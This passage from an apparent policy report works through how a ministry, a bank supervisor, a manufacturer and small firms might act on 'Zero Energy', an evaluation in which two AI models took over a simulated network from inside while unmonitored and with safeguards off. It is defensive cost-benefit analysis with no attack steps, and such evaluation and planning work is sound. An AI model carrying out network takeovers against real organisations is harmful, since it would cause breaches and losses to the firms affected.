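Suppose a ministry has to decide in December 2026 whether to write to businesses about Zero Energy, and to which ones. The exact claim is that two OpenAI models took over a fairly well-protected simulated network from inside in all 23 completed runs. The ministry cannot check whether the test conditions apply at thousands of firms, but it can list them in the letter so that recipients can check for themselves: nobody was watching, the safeguards were off and the attack began inside. On access to such models, the letter can cite the NCSC's judgement that open models will probably have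 comparable ability during 2027.

The ministry should recommend backups, updates and secure logins whatever the score. The score mainly affects how urgent the letter sounds and who receives it.

The cost rule can help decide who should receive the letter. Suppose it goes to 20,000 firms and each spends £500 of staff time on it, or £10 million in total. A firm that follows the advice spends another £3,000 and cuts its chance of a £400,000 breach by two percentage points. That reduction is worth £8,000, so the firm gains £5,000 after paying the £3,000. The letter covers its £10 million cost if 2,000 firms, or one in ten, follow the advice.

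If the ministry writes only to firms without basic protection, each firm that acts might cut its risk by three percentage points and gain £9,000. About one in 18 would then have to act for the letters to be worthwhile. The ministry therefore needs to know which firms lack protection and how many usually respond, and a cyber range can't measure either.

Waiting for attacks to rise would leave firms exposed while they replace old systems, which takes months. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, did not wait for a rise when he warned of more incidents in November. Martin reports that Horne pointed to the surge in repairs, including more than a thousand in one month to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A ministry can reasonably issue a warning on that kind of evidence if it says clearly that the rise in attacks is a forecast. It should review the letter when an open model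 solves Zero Energy, or at the end of March 2027 if none has by then.

### A bank supervisor timing examinations

A supervisor with one team of examiners has to decide which of two banks to examine first. The small bank has nobody on duty at night, as in Zero Energy, and the large one has a round-the-clock security team.

The formula given earlier for the US pause in examinations also gives the expected cost of a month's delay here. Suppose the supervisor judges that the new models triple the chance of exploitation at the small bank.

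| | Small bank | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a serious weakness | 30% | 10% |
| Monthly chance of exploitation, before the result | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Monthly chance of exploitation, after the result | 0.6% | 0.2%, if the security team can stop the models |
| Loss | £40 million | £250 million |
| Cost of a month's delay, before | £24,000 | £50,000 |
| Cost of a month's delay, after | £72,000 | £50,000 |

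Zero Energy had no security team, so it provides no evidence that the large bank's team would stop the models. The result appears to put the small bank first, but the large bank should come first if its monthly chance of exploitation rises by more than 44%, because its delay would then cost more than £72,000.

Before moving anyone, the supervisor can ask the large bank when it last rehearsed an attack at night, how long the team took to notice and who had the authority to disconnect systems. Convincing answers would be a reason to visit the small bank first, and poor ones a reason to start with the large bank. Whatever the score, the supervisor should immediately ask the small bank who would respond to an alert at 3 am.

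The supervisor should revisit its order when AISI or anyone else tests these models against active defenders.

### A manufacturer setting patch deadlines

A manufacturer with 300 employees wants to know how quickly it must install security updates. It has 12 systems that outsiders can reach from the internet, along with office computers and production machines. Its IT staff work weekdays.

Zero Energy provides little evidence about patching, so records of real exploitation are more relevant. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, 132 of the flaws published between March and December 2025 entered CISA's catalogue within about seven months. Of these, 92 (70%) were added within 30 days of publication. In a separate count, 70 of 130, or just over half, were added within a week. Exploitation can also begin well before a flaw enters the catalogue. A monthly patching schedule is therefore too slow for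 the flaws that attackers exploit fastest.

But the 132 flaws were only about one in 300 of those published, so the firm does not need to rush every update. It can base its deadlines on two of the SSVC questions, exposure and exploitation.

| System | Attackers known to be exploiting the flaw | No known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable from the internet | Same day, or disconnect | One working day |
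| Office computers and internal servers | Three days | Monthly |
| Production machines | Restrict access at once, update at the next planned stop | Next planned stop |

These deadlines are illustrative. US federal agencies typically have two to three weeks to fix a newly catalogued flaw, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), while the NCSC wants internet-facing systems patched within hours. The one-working-day deadline falls short of that advice over a weekend, so the firm has to decide whether to pay for weekend cover.

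Suppose the firm's IT supplier would install urgent updates at any hour for £30,000 a year. An attack that stopped production would cost the firm £1.5 million. The chance of such an attack through the 12 systems is 6% a year, and the contract would halve that chance. The expected saving is 3% of £1.5 million, or £45,000 a year, so the contract seems worthwhile.

However, the firm could first take eight of the 12 systems off the internet for £5,000. If all 12 are equally risky, this would cut the chance of an attack from 6% to 2%, which is worth £60,000 a year. The contract would then cut the chance by only one more percentage point, which is worth £15,000, or half the contract's price. It would become worthwhile again if the chance of an attack through the remaining four systems rose above 4%.

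Taking unneeded systems off the internet is therefore worth doing now, but the value of the contract depends on how dangerous attackers become. The firm should reconsider the contract if the NCSC reports that criminals are routinely exploiting new flaws within a day, and in any case after three months.

Production machines need separate treatment. Hellsten and colleagues note that EPSS scores for some industrial equipment are very low because criminals find it hard to make money from attacking it. A low score does not mean an attack would do little damage. Attackers often reach industrial equipment through the machines that connect it to the office network, so the manufacturer should identify those machines and give them shorter deadlines than the rest of the plant.

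### When to pay for a specialist

A specialist is worth paying for when their answer could change an expensive decision. Suppose the firm considering the £80,000 control, which halves the chance of a £2 million loss, thinks its yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. After its cost, the control would gain the firm an expected £70,000 if the risk is 15% and lose it £30,000 if the risk is 5%. Buying it without further investigation therefore gains £20,000 on average.

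If a specialist could tell the firm which figure was right, the firm would buy the control only if it was 15%. Its average gain would be half of £70,000, or £35,000. The information is therefore worth up to £15,000, and less if the specialist could be wrong. If the firm would buy the control whichever figure was right, the information is worth nothing for this decision.

Outside help also makes sense when nobody at the firm or its supplier knows the answer to an important question, or when a mistake could injure people, as with some industrial equipment. A firm that suspects an intruder is already inside its systems should call an incident response company straight away and leave the procedure for later.

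A firm might consider a red-team exercise. The NCSC's guide to such exercises, *Adversary simulation*, is intended for medium-sized and large organisations, and the NCSC runs an assurance scheme for providers. A firm with nobody watching its alerts already knows it would probably miss the red team, so it should arrange monitoring first.

### Should small firms simply follow national advice?

A company with 15 employees doesn't need to read AI cyber evaluations to decide on precautions that are worth taking whatever the models score. It should switch on automatic updates, use passkeys and test its backups. The NCSC already recommends basic precautions, knows more about attackers than the company does, and has changed its basic advice little from one model to the next.

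The company still cannot learn from national advice which of its own systems are at risk. An owner who doesn't know which systems face the internet cannot act on a demand to patch them within hours. KBY Technologies suggests listing every internet-facing service, naming someone responsible for each and marking those that the firm cannot patch within a day. A small company can ask its IT supplier to do this and to switch off any service nobody needs.

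The company needs the rest of the procedure only when someone proposes a large expense that the national advice does not include. If a salesperson uses the Zero Energy result to sell a monitoring system for £20,000 a year, the owner can ask which of the test's conditions apply to the company and how much the product would reduce the chance of a breach. If a breach would cost £200,000, the system would have to reduce the annual chance of one by more than ten percentage points to be worth its price.
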